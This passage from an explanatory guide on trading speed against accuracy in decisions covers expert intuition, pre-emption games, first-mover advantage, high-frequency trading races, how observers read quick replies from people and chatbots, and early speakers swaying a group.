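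Two other results count against the heuristic at this level. Raab and colleagues expected better players to list fewer moves, but those players listed more, with significant correlations of 0.23 to 0.46. Moves were also better without time pressure, with average expert ratings rising from 2.32 to 2.93, a little under half a standard deviation. Raab and colleagues suggest that taking the first idea becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. The two studies fit that suggestion, but both used the same four positions, and nobody has established how skilled a player has to be.

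Outside chess, it is often unclear who counts as an expert. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing traditions, addressed this in a joint paper in 2009. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Kahneman had studied confident judgements that turned out to be wrong, including his own assessments of army recruits. They agreed that a quick judgement deserves trust if the setting is regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn those clues. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure in a setting where nothing can be learned.

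Chess meets both conditions, as do some parts of nursing and firefighting. Kahneman and Klein doubted that stock picking or long-range political forecasting does. Howard cites a similar contrast from economics, in which drivers learn through practice which traffic signals to pay attention to, but that practice is unlikely to help them if the car spins out.

By this standard, Mara's quick answer deserves only partial trust. She may have handled dozens of renewals, but the firm finds out how a supplier performs only if it keeps that supplier, so she never learns when she was wrong to recommend dropping one. She may also be very good at spotting from a delivery record that a supplier is struggling, because she soon sees whether shipments arrive late, but no better than anyone else at predicting the price of steel in two years. The manager should ask which of these judgements her recommendation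 depends on.

### Whether abler people have better first answers

Intelligent people may do well partly because they distrust their first answers and correct them. A well-known puzzle seems to support this. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents.

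In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer each problem twice. The first time, people had only a few seconds and also had to remember a pattern of dots, which was meant to leave them little capacity for careful reasoning. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. Most people whose final answer was right had already been right the first time.

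In 2020 Matthieu Raoelison, Valerie Thompson and De Neys added tests of cognitive ability. People with higher scores more often corrected a wrong first answer, but ability more strongly predicted getting the first answer right. The invented figures below illustrate the pattern.

| | 100 people with high scores | 100 people with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 10 | 7 |
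| Right at first, then wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong both times | 43 | 75 |

After reflection, 55 high scorers and 22 low scorers are right, a gap of 33. The gap was already 29 after the first answers, so reflection accounts for little of the difference. It still adds eight right answers among the high scorers and four among the low scorers, so a second look that takes a minute is worth taking when the stake is $100. Able people can trust their intuition more because their first answers are better, but they still gain from checking.

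Critics can reply that a first answer is not necessarily intuitive. An able person may do in four seconds the same reasoning that takes someone else thirty, even while remembering a set of dots. The deadline and the memory task make this harder, but no experiment can guarantee that they prevent it. Whether the quick answer came from intuition or fast reasoning hardly matters to a manager, because it is just as good either way. It matters more for training, since slow reasoning and trained recognition may need different kinds of practice.

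The first answers may also reflect earlier learning. Many able people have met similar puzzles at school, and reasoning that was once slow has become quick. In a 2021 experiment by Esther Boissin, De Neys and colleagues, many people who had been wrong gave the right first answer to new versions of the problem after a short explanation of the solution. One good first answer is therefore not enough to tell whether it came from teaching or ability.

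Other tests suggest that reflection helps less than its defenders hope. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick reported 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, with 72,310 participants. They tried many ways of making people think again, but participants often kept the wrong answer, some even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Asking Mara to take another look may therefore help little if she only rereads her own reasoning. She is more likely to find a mistake if she does something that could prove her wrong, such as adding up the total or asking the supplier's other customers about delays.

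These puzzles have a single right answer that anyone can check, and the experiments used short problems with no consequences for the participants. Able people's first answers may not be as good in a decision about a supplier, where necessary facts may be missing.

### A checklist

1. Ask whether anything you could learn would change the decision. If not, decide now.
2. Estimate the stake and the cost of an hour, and set a time limit before you start. If the stake is small, make the limit short.
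3. If you are waiting for a particular fact, count the cost of the whole wait, and compare it with what the fact is worth.
4. Trust a quick answer more when the person has made many similar decisions, has found out how they went, and sees nothing unusual about this one. Ignore how confident they sound.
5. Write down the first answer before thinking further. If you do this for a few months, you will see how often a second look improves your answers and how long it needs to be.
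6. When you check an answer, look for something that could prove it wrong.
7. If two options still look equally good when the time runs out, pick either one.

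## Deciding when being first is worth more than being right

A rival may take an opportunity while a firm is still working on a better answer. Suppose a customer wants a machine part redesigned and will give the order to the first firm that offers a design. Mara's firm could offer a design today that has a 70% chance of working, or do more testing and offer one with a 90% chance. A working design earns the firm $100,000, and a faulty one costs it $50,000 in refunds and repairs.

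An offer today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 thousand dollars on average. A later offer is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 thousand on average if the order is still open, and nothing if a rival has taken it. If *q* is the chance that a rival takes the order first, waiting is worth 85 × (1 − *q*) thousand. The firm should act today if *q* exceeds 1 − 55/85, or about 35%.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake.

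| Loss if the design fails | Value of an offer today | Value of waiting, with no rival | Act today if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| 50 | 55 | 85 | 35% |
| 100 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 200 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| 250 | −5 | 65 | never |

Once the loss exceeds about $233,000, an offer today loses money on average, so the firm should keep testing however close the rival is.

The chance of losing the order, *q*, also grows with the length of the tests. If a rival takes 30 days on average and is equally likely to move on any day, *q* reaches 35% after 13 days and 86% after 58. With $50,000 at risk, a week of tests is worth doing, but a month is not.

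The example assumes that a firm that comes second gets nothing, which may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A rival who rushes may also have a 30% chance of failing, and the customer might then come back. In that case, the threshold for *q* rises from 35% to 50% when the possible loss is 50, and when the possible loss is 200, it is better to wait even if the rival is certain to go first. If instead the rival's success would cost Mara's firm $40,000 of existing business, then with a possible loss of 50 the firm should act once *q* exceeds 24%.

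### When both sides try to be first

The rival can do the same calculation. Suppose both firms test at the same pace and know it. If Mara's firm plans to make its offer when its design has a 90% chance of working, the rival can take the order by moving at 89%. Mara's firm should then move at 88%, and so on. An offer with a chance *p* of working is worth 150*p* − 50, so each firm gains by undercutting the other until *p* falls to about 33%, where the order is worth nothing to either firm and the customer gets a design that will probably fail.

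Economists call this a pre-emption game. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole analysed it for firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption makes going first no more profitable than going second. In the example, if the losing firm could expect $20,000 of repair work, the undercutting would stop at 47%, where an offer is also worth $20,000. A larger penalty for failure also makes firms wait longer. With a loss of $200,000, neither firm would make an offer below 67%.

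Fudenberg and Tirole also found limits to this logic. When more than two firms compete, going first and going second need not be equally profitable. And if the gain from jumping ahead is small enough, two firms can reach an equilibrium in which both adopt late, which is better for both. This could happen if each firm could copy the other's part within days, because moving early would win only a few days of extra sales.

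Firms often don't know whether they have a rival. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models two possible competitors that enter at random, secret times, and each learns of the other only when the other moves. This secrecy tends to reduce how much they waste by hurrying. The pressure to move doesn't necessarily grow over time. A rival is more likely to have entered as the weeks pass, but each week without a move from one is also some evidence that there is no rival.

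Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with a tiny lead can make its rivals give up early. A small lead is much less valuable if a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader, for example by finding a different route to the invention.

### Pioneers and followers

The business version of the argument is first-mover advantage, the idea that the first firm in a market gains a lead that later firms cannot easily close. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the theory and evidence and identified three main sources of this lead. The first firm can get ahead in technology by learning from experience or winning a patent, it can secure scarce assets such as raw materials before its rivals do, and its customers may find it expensive to switch to a later brand.

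The same review lists four advantages of coming later. Followers can benefit from what the pioneer spent, for instance on teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clearer what customers want and which technology works. A change in technology can give them a new way to enter the market. And the pioneer may be slow to adapt because of its existing factories, contracts and habits.

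Followers have often used these advantages to overtake pioneers. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories through reports published at the time. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers held only about 10% of the market on average. The firms that led the market in its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and they did much better in the long run. Earlier studies had found larger advantages for pioneers, but they relied largely on surveys of surviving firms, which left out failed pioneers and may have included successful firms that wrongly reported being first.

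Golder and Tellis's comparison has its own selection effect, because it picks out early leaders after they have succeeded and leaves out the firms that also entered late but disappeared. The failure rate of pioneers is therefore stronger evidence than the success of early leaders. That rate counts against the idea that being first is enough, but it does not show that a typical firm does better by waiting.

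Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) argue in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, a retrospective written ten years after their review, that pioneers often miss the best opportunities because the technology and the market are still uncertain, and that they may acquire the wrong resources. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, Lieberman became arguably the loudest sceptic in the field he had helped to start.

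### Acting before an opponent can adjust

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, made a different case for speed. He described a fight as a repeated loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding, so the opponent's moves are always out of date. One of his examples was the Korean War, where American F-86 fighters did well against MiG-15s, which could climb faster. He attributed this partly to the F-86's better view and powered controls, which let its pilots notice a change and switch manoeuvres sooner. The pilots' training and experience also differed, so the example is weak evidence. Boyd mostly presented the idea in briefings and never turned it into a theory that others could easily test.

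In Boyd's contests, a quick mistake can do little harm because the next turn of the loop may correct it. The value of speed depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose the right action changes every 10 seconds. Someone who always chooses correctly but takes four seconds to decide is doing the right thing 60% of the time. Someone who takes one second and chooses correctly 70% of the time is doing the right thing 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). But if the right action changes only once a minute, the slower person does better, by 93% to 69%. A faster loop also does little good if a person misreads the situation every time, and Boyd himself put great weight on orientation, the step in which a person makes sense of what they see.

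Two studies of automated systems measured the losses from lateness and poor judgement separately. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small program to imitate an expert script in a shooting game. The script hit 95.5% of its shots, but only 86.8% when the researchers made it wait as long as the program needed for each answer, a drop of 8.7 percentage points due to lateness. The program itself hit 80.0%, a further drop of 6.8 points due to weaker judgement. On a second computer with steadier timing, the loss from lateness disappeared, but weaker judgement still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points. In a simulated inspection line, where each part reached a sorting gate after 400 milliseconds, delay did not hurt a script with perfect information until it missed that deadline, after which its answers were useless.

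*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests AI language models on simulated tasks, such as a support call, in which each answer stays in force until the next one arrives. The score is the share of time that the answer in force is right, averaged over slow and fast streams of events. Turning off reasoning made two OpenAI models answer faster, but it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 52.1% to 55.5% and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 45.5% to 30.9%. When response time was ignored, 81.9% of Terra's answers were still right without reasoning, while Luna's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5%. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six main systems when new information arrived only every eight seconds. It typically took more than two seconds to answer but was almost never wrong.

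### A market where speed has a price

In financial markets, researchers can measure what it is worth to be first. A modern stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell and processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, New York offers for a fund that tracks the same index are out of date for a few milliseconds. Fast traders try to accept those offers before the firms that posted them can cancel, a practice called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

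Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that trading firms race for speed because of a flaw in how exchanges work. They estimated that exploiting out-of-date prices between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index was worth about $75 million a year. In 2010 a company finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, so firms had to be faster to catch it, but the profit on each one barely changed.

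The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two firms would share $100 million of these profits equally if neither invested in speed. A faster connection costs $30 million and wins the whole amount from a slower rival. A firm that invests alone makes $70 million instead of $50 million. If its rival invests, it makes $20 million by investing too and nothing by not investing. So both invest, and each makes $20 million instead of $50 million. Other investors also pay, because the firms that post offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover what they lose to snipers.

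*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK shares during nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading records leave out. The average share among the top 100 had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and these accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when measured one second later. Six firms won 82% of all races.

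These small sums add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. The $5 billion figure is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of UK trading. The research doesn't show that fast trading as a whole harms investors, and Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the move from human to electronic trading has made markets cheaper to use.

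Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, so traders would compete on price. A firm five millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last five millionths of a second of an interval, a one in 20,000 chance.

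The main objection is that prices cannot adjust between auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading systems, cites theoretical work finding that when news arrives unpredictably, auctions work best when they run far more often than news arrives. Some European venues run periodic auctions, and a regulator's review found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from other markets.

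The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which made the opposite change in 2020, from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that traders who post offers lost substantially more to faster or better-informed traders, as the theory predicts. Reductions in other trading costs only partly offset these losses. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage. Newer research that Aldridge describes found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports lower trading costs and more stable prices after the switch, but it was published by Citadel Securities,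 which makes its money from high-speed trading. None of this tests the proposal by Budish and colleagues very well, because Taiwan's auctions were 50 times further apart than the ones they suggest.

Another remedy is to sell the head start. In April 2025 Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, began auctioning a 200-millisecond advantage over other traders, one minute at a time. Before that, traders had tried to be first by sending many copies of the same transaction. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) compared Arbitrum with four similar networks over the two months before and after the change. Repeated transactions fell relative to the other networks, and Arbitrum's revenue from auctions and failed transactions rose. The estimates for Arbitrum alone imply that repeated transactions fell by roughly 36% to 44%. Traders still gain by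 being first, but their money goes to the platform instead of the race. Traders without the head start also failed more often.

### How to recognise a contest that does not reward speed

High-frequency traders hardly have to choose between being first and being right, because they all see the same signal and know what it means. They also do most of their thinking beforehand, when they write their trading programs. A person facing a new question at work has neither advantage, so it is worth checking whether being first matters.

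The first thing to find out is how and when the prize will be awarded. If a customer will compare all offers on the first of the month, an offer on the tenth of the previous month gains nothing over one on the thirtieth. The simulated inspection line worked the same way, since an answer after 380 milliseconds was as good as an instant one. The best policy then is to use all the time before the deadline except a margin for unexpected delays.

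The value of being first also depends on what the second firm could still get. Speed matters less if a follower can copy the leader cheaply, sell to different customers or overtake it with a better product. It matters more if the first firm will secure a patent, the only source of a material, or customers who will find it hard to leave. If nobody can name something the first firm would get that later firms could not, there is probably little reason to hurry.

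A firm's own record is better evidence of urgency than a seller's claim that another buyer is interested, because the seller benefits from being believed whether or not the claim is true. If Mara's firm kept testing on its last 20 orders and lost two of them to a faster rival, *q* is about 10%, far below the 35% at which it should act at once. The estimate only has to be good enough to show which side of the threshold *q* is on.

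Mara may also be able to change the contest. A customer who gives the order to the first offer encourages firms to send poor designs, and would do better to set a date and judge all the offers together, as in a batch auction. Mara could suggest this. She could also ask for a small trial order, which would reduce the loss if the design failed, or for a promise to keep the order open until her firm finishes its tests. If *q* is 50% and a failure costs $50,000, her firm's best choice without that promise is an offer today, worth $55,000 on average. With the promise, it could expect $85,000, so the promise is worth up to $30,000.

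## Reading intelligence from quick answers

A quick answer can impress people before anyone knows whether it is right. Mara's colleagues decided she was the most intelligent person in the room after hearing one recommendation. Perceived intelligence is observers' judgment of how intelligent a person is, whether or not it matches the person's test results. Observers also use speed to judge how charming, keen, careful or sure a person is, and they may be right about one of these and wrong about another.

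### Quick people and charisma

In 2016 William von Hippel and colleagues asked whether quick thinkers seem more charismatic to their friends. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies with 417 participants in all. Participants took intelligence and personality tests, then answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study they also had to find a dot or identify a pattern quickly. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. Faster people got higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence and personality.

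In *Fast Thinkers Are More Charismatic*, an American Association for Physician Leadership interview, von Hippel says that fast participants could name a gem in 400 milliseconds, while slow ones took more than 900. Hardly anyone gave a wrong answer. He had expected IQ to matter more than speed, but it did not predict charisma once he controlled for speed. He thinks speed matters because quick people can consider several replies before the moment passes. A long pause can also give offence. When his brother told their parents that he was getting married, they took so long to congratulate him that everyone knew they disapproved.

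The result is limited. One of the three ratings asked how quick-witted the person was, so the friends were partly rating what the speed test measured. They also knew the participants well, unlike an interviewer meeting a candidate for the first time. Speed did not predict how well people handled conflict or read other people's feelings, although the researchers had expected it to. The second study used a longer list of social skills and also found no link. The friends did not rate intelligence, so we need other studies to find out whether observers can judge it.

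### How well observers judge intelligence

Researchers often study judgements of intelligence with a lens model, which treats a person's behaviour as a set of cues. A cue is valid if people who score higher on intelligence tests show more of it, and observers use a cue if they give higher ratings to people who show it. Observers make mistakes when they use invalid cues or overlook valid ones.

Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, measured 13 audible and visible cues. Strangers then judged people's intelligence from sound and picture together, sound alone, picture alone or a written transcript. Five of the cues accounted for nearly half of the variation in measured intelligence, and the audible cues were much more closely related to it than the visible ones. Observers also relied mostly on what they heard. Those who only listened were more accurate than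 those who could also see the person, so the picture may have been a distraction. People may notice a pause before an answer so readily partly because it is audible.

People can also fake some of the cues. In 2007 Nora Murphy filmed people in conversation and asked some of them to try to appear intelligent. Judges who watched the videos rated these people as more intelligent than the others, but their conversation partners did not. The judges' ratings matched IQ scores only for the people who were not trying to impress. Looking at the other person while speaking was a valid cue, since people with higher IQs did it more. But people who were trying to appear intelligent also did it more, and got higher ratings for it. This is a problem for interviewers, because nearly every candidate is trying to appear intelligent.

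Accuracy also varies with the setting and the observer. *Intelligence is an illusion* compared first impressions from a social situation with scores on three intelligence tests, including Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test. The correlation was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. If that were the true figure, whichever of two people made the more intelligent first impression would actually be the more intelligent about 54% of the time. PsyPost's *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* describes a study in which more intelligent people judged the intelligence of strangers in short videos more accurately, while empathy and openness made no difference. Most of the participants were university students, and watching a video is easier than running an interview.

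None of these studies isolates the effect of a quick reply on perceived intelligence. Even a perfect observer could learn only a little about someone's intelligence from how quickly they reply, because speed on simple tasks is only modestly related to intelligence.

### What employers read into a quick reply

Employers care about how quickly people answer their messages, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. *Speed Is a Signal* (Hart, VanEpps and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 11.66 million records from Fiverr, a website where clients hire freelancers. Freelancers who replied later were much less likely to get the job, even when the delay was only 5 to 10 minutes. These data alone can't show that replying quickly won the job. Freelancers who reply at once may also be keener or less busy, and a client may simply hire the first suitable person.

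The researchers therefore ran three main experiments with 3,603 participants, in which they varied the reply time themselves. Participants were still more likely to hire the faster person, whom they expected to be more responsive in future. That inference is reasonable, because someone who answers the first message within minutes may well answer the next one as quickly. But Korn Ferry's *The Shocking Trick to Getting Hired* reports that some recruiters also rated faster candidates as warmer and more competent, and that speed tended to outweigh weaker ratings on other qualities.

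A quick reply helps only if the employer believes a person wrote it. UC San Diego's *Looking for Work?* reports that fast replies lost their appeal when participants thought they were automatic or written by AI.

### When thinking longer looks better

The timing of a reply to a message mostly shows when the person looked at the message. People watching someone make a decision often want to see some thought. In *Thought Calibration* (2014), Kupor, Tormala and colleagues tested whether the amount of thought observers want depends on how hard the decision looks.

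In the first experiment, 116 students read about Ted, who was choosing between two microwaves. In the easy version, they differed only in colour. In the hard version, each had features that the other's list did not mention, such as an automatic popcorn setting or a child lock. Ted took either 30 seconds or nearly ten minutes, and always chose the same microwave. In the second experiment, about a hundred people read about Steve, a blackjack player who took another card after either a little thought or a lot. His cards added up to either 5, where another card can't hurt, or 15, where another card may take him over 21 and lose him the hand. In the third, 347 people waited online while a supposed partner called Mark took either 15 or 90 seconds to choose between the microwaves. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7.

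| | Easy, little thought | Easy, much thought | Hard, little thought | Hard, much thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good Ted's decision was | 5.16 | 4.70 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| Openness to Steve's advice | 4.30 | 3.25 | 2.64 | 4.17 |
| Openness to Mark's advice | 4.38 | 3.91 | 3.57 | 4.27 |

Observers preferred the person who thought longer about a hard decision and the person who thought less about an easy one. The preference for more thought on hard decisions was generally stronger, and the difference in how people rated Ted's easy decision could have been due to chance. Observers also liked people more when those people seemed to have thought for the right length of time.

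Participants may have paid unusual attention to time. In the first two experiments, they were told how much thought the person had put in, and in the third, they were asked whether Mark had thought for the right length of time and then whether they liked him. In a busy meeting, people may not notice the difference between 15 and 90 seconds.

In *Timescale Halo*, observers rated people who moved at an average speed as cleverer and more compassionate than those who moved slowly or quickly. The researchers attribute this to a generally better impression of anyone who moves at a normal pace. These were judgments of people's movement rather than their decisions, but they count against the idea that faster people always look cleverer.

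### A delay as a sign of doubt

Observers also treat a delay as a sign that the person was unsure, which can help or harm the slow person depending on what they were unsure about. Philippe van de Calseyde tested this in experiments for his doctoral thesis, which formed the basis of *Decision time as information in judgment and choice*, published with two colleagues in 2014.

In one experiment, 78 students imagined job offers from two companies. Company A offered €40,000 a year, and Company B offered €41,000 and always took five days to make its offer. When A also took five days, only one of 26 students chose it. When A took four days, six of 26 did, and when A made its offer immediately, 16 of 26 did. The students seem to have concluded from A's immediate offer that B had hesitated about hiring them. A preference for whichever company came first would not explain the result, because A also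 came first when it took four days.

The same thing happened with real money. Students could share €12 with an investor who had trusted them with €4, or €13.50 with one who had trusted them with €4.50. Both investors were computer programs, though the students did not know it. Thirty percent of students chose the first investor when it took 25 seconds to decide and the second took 28. When the first took four seconds and the second still took 28, 53% chose the first, and students rated the second as far more doubtful than in the first case.

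The preference reversed when the answer was no. In another experiment, 101 students tried to buy notebooks from two sellers, one asking €8 and the other €9. Both sellers rejected each student's first offer. When both took 26 seconds to refuse, 10% of students chose to continue bargaining with the more expensive seller. When the cheaper seller refused after three seconds, 72% did. Students took a slow refusal as a sign that the seller had been tempted.

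Van de Calseyde also looked at 97 auditions from the television contest *The Voice* in which at least two coaches turned their chairs to show that they wanted the singer. Singers chose the last coach to turn in 26 of these auditions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the coaches who turned early may also have argued harder for the singer afterwards.

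Doubt can make a person look more moral. In a 2013 experiment by Clayton Critcher and colleagues, observers judged someone who kept a lost wallet after hesitating to be less dishonest than someone who kept it at once. Evans and van de Calseyde, in *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation*, found that people expect quick deciders to be either very selfish or very generous when contributing to a shared fund.

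Observers have some reason to take a slow decision as a sign of doubt. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that people often choose faster when they have a stronger preference, as the drift diffusion model predicts. PsyPost's *Decision speed* describes an experiment in which 46 observers watched other people divide money and sometimes saw only how long each decision took. Even then, they could infer something about how generous the deciders were, because people slow down when two divisions appeal to them almost equally.

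Judging people by their response times works best when the observer sees the same person make many similar decisions. One slow answer could also come from caution, a long question or a bad telephone line. A manager can compare an employee's pause with their usual one, but an interviewer who has known a candidate for ten minutes can't.

### Why the same speed can count for or against someone

An observer who can't check an answer has to compare how likely good and poor deciders are to answer at that speed. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that a new colleague is good at this kind of decision, and that poor deciders answer quickly half the time, whatever the question, because they often guess. The table shows what he should conclude under some invented assumptions about good deciders.

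| | Good deciders who answer quickly | Chance the colleague is good, after a quick answer | Chance the colleague is good, after a slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 64% | 17% |
| Hard question | 20% | 29% | 62% |
| Hard question the colleague has met before | 70% | 58% | 38% |

The quick answer counts in the colleague's favour if the question is easy or they have met it before, and against them if it is hard and unfamiliar. The manager's existing opinion matters too. If he had been 90% sure that the colleague was good, a quick answer to a hard, unfamiliar question would lower that only to 78%. So two managers can watch the same colleague and reasonably reach opposite opinions.

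Higher stakes should have a similar effect to greater difficulty. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a good decider has more reason to check, so a quick answer is more likely to come from someone careless. The experiments by Kupor and van de Calseyde did not vary the stakes, so they did not test this prediction.

The rule Kupor's observers followed is roughly right, since people who scored high on the matrix puzzles were quicker than others on the easy problems and slower on the hard ones. But such differences in speed can be too small to notice, as they were in the PISA mathematics data.

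A bigger problem is that observers judge difficulty from their own point of view. If the contract renewal looks hard to the manager, Mara's quick answer may seem careless to him, even though she is quick because she knows the supplier well. Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The bat-and-ball puzzle looks simple, so someone who immediately gives the wrong answer, "10 cents," may seem bright to anyone who hasn't worked it out.

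### Fast and slow machines

People apply similar reasoning to machines, but they have different ideas about what machines find hard. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In one, 486 people judged sales forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. They rated the colleague's slow forecasts as more accurate than the quick ones (4.85 against 3.34 out of 7), but the algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its quick ones (4.69 against 4.91).

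Participants saw slowness as a sign of effort in both the colleague and the algorithm. But about 80% said forecasting was difficult for a person, and about as many said it was easy for an algorithm. They therefore gave the colleague credit for effort, but not the algorithm. When the researchers told people that a forecast was very difficult because there was little information, slower forecasts seemed more accurate whether from a person or an algorithm.

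That research dealt with forecasting programs that return a number, whereas chatbots write their answers out on the screen. In *Worth the Wait?* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that an instant chatbot answer can look worse. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, if a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and showing a stored one. New answers appeared as the chatbot wrote them, typically over 4.3 seconds. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually too, but a software flaw made them appear in about 0.3 seconds.

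Stored answers appeared at once, while visitors watched new ones appear. In 474 votes that picked a winner between the two, the stored answer won 22% of the time. For 265 texts that had won or lost votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when visitors watched it appear and 29% when it appeared at once, so the wording was not the cause. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

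This doesn't mean that chatbots should be slow. Chen and colleagues separately analyzed 324,029 conversations, looking at answers that took longer because the servers were busy. Slower answers were no more likely to win, and when the wait doubled, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from a base of 23%. In data on about 4.4 million replies, ChatGPT users were also less likely to continue a conversation after a slow reply.

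An instant page of text may look as though no work went into it, or text may be easier to follow when it appears gradually. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The stored answers were also mostly for short questions that many visitors had asked, so people may react differently to an instant answer to a long and unusual question.

### What to ask before counting a quick reply

An interviewer or manager can ask about a person's speed instead of guessing what it means. These steps work for one candidate or a colleague like Mara.

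1. Before you ask a question, decide whether a good answer needs only knowledge or also some working out. A quick reply to the first kind is mild evidence that the person knows the subject. A quick reply to the second kind needs the checks below.
2. Tell everyone that they may think for a minute before answering and that you won't mark them down for it. People who pause will then look less doubtful, and people who would otherwise hurry may not.
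3. Score what the person said before you consider how long it took. Better still, give your notes to someone who was not in the room and ask them to score the answer.
4. Ask whether the person has dealt with the question before. If so, give them credit for experience, and find out what has changed since. Mara's view of the supplier may be a year out of date.
5. Ask which other answer they considered and why they rejected it. Someone who knows the subject can usually name a serious alternative, even if they dismissed it in a second.
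6. Change an important fact and ask again. If the supplier had replaced its management last month, would Mara still want only one year? A person who is repeating an old answer may not notice that the new fact matters.
7. If the answer was slow, ask what took the time. The person may have been reading, translating from another language or checking a figure. If they were torn between two options, ask what would settle it, because the doubt may be justified.
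8. If the job needs quick answers, test for that separately, with several typical questions, and give speed its own score. Treat a prompt reply to an email as evidence about how promptly the person replies to emails.
9. If you still can't tell why an answer was quick or slow, leave the speed out of your judgement.

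## Keeping the first speaker from deciding for the group

When Mara's three colleagues look up from the summary, they already know her answer but haven't formed their own. If they read the rest of the page with a one-year renewal in mind, the manager may have one opinion about the supplier and three people who went along with it. He can't tell this apart from four opinions that each person reached alone.

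Tump, Wollny-Huttarsch and colleagues (2024) found in *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* that other people's choices, even strangers', influence us more when we learn of them sooner. This may be partly because an early answer has more time to affect someone who is still deciding.

### Pairs who saw each other's answers

Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, examined what happens when a hasty person and a careful one decide side by side. They recruited 114 people online and had 42 pairs left after excluding dropouts and invalid trials. In each trial, participants saw three pictures a second for up to ten seconds, each with 40 red and blue dots, and judged which colour was more common. A right answer earned 100 points (two pence), minus two points for every second taken,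 and a wrong one earned nothing. Everyone did 76 trials alone, then 76 with an anonymous partner watching the same dots. In the paired trials, each person's choice appeared on the partner's screen as soon as they made it. Nobody could change an answer, each person earned money only for their own accuracy, and the correct colour appeared after every trial.

Participants working alone took 2.27 seconds on average and were right 67.4% of the time. Slower people were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.57). In this task, faster people were usually faster because they required less evidence before answering (a lower threshold), and differences in skill had very little effect on response time.

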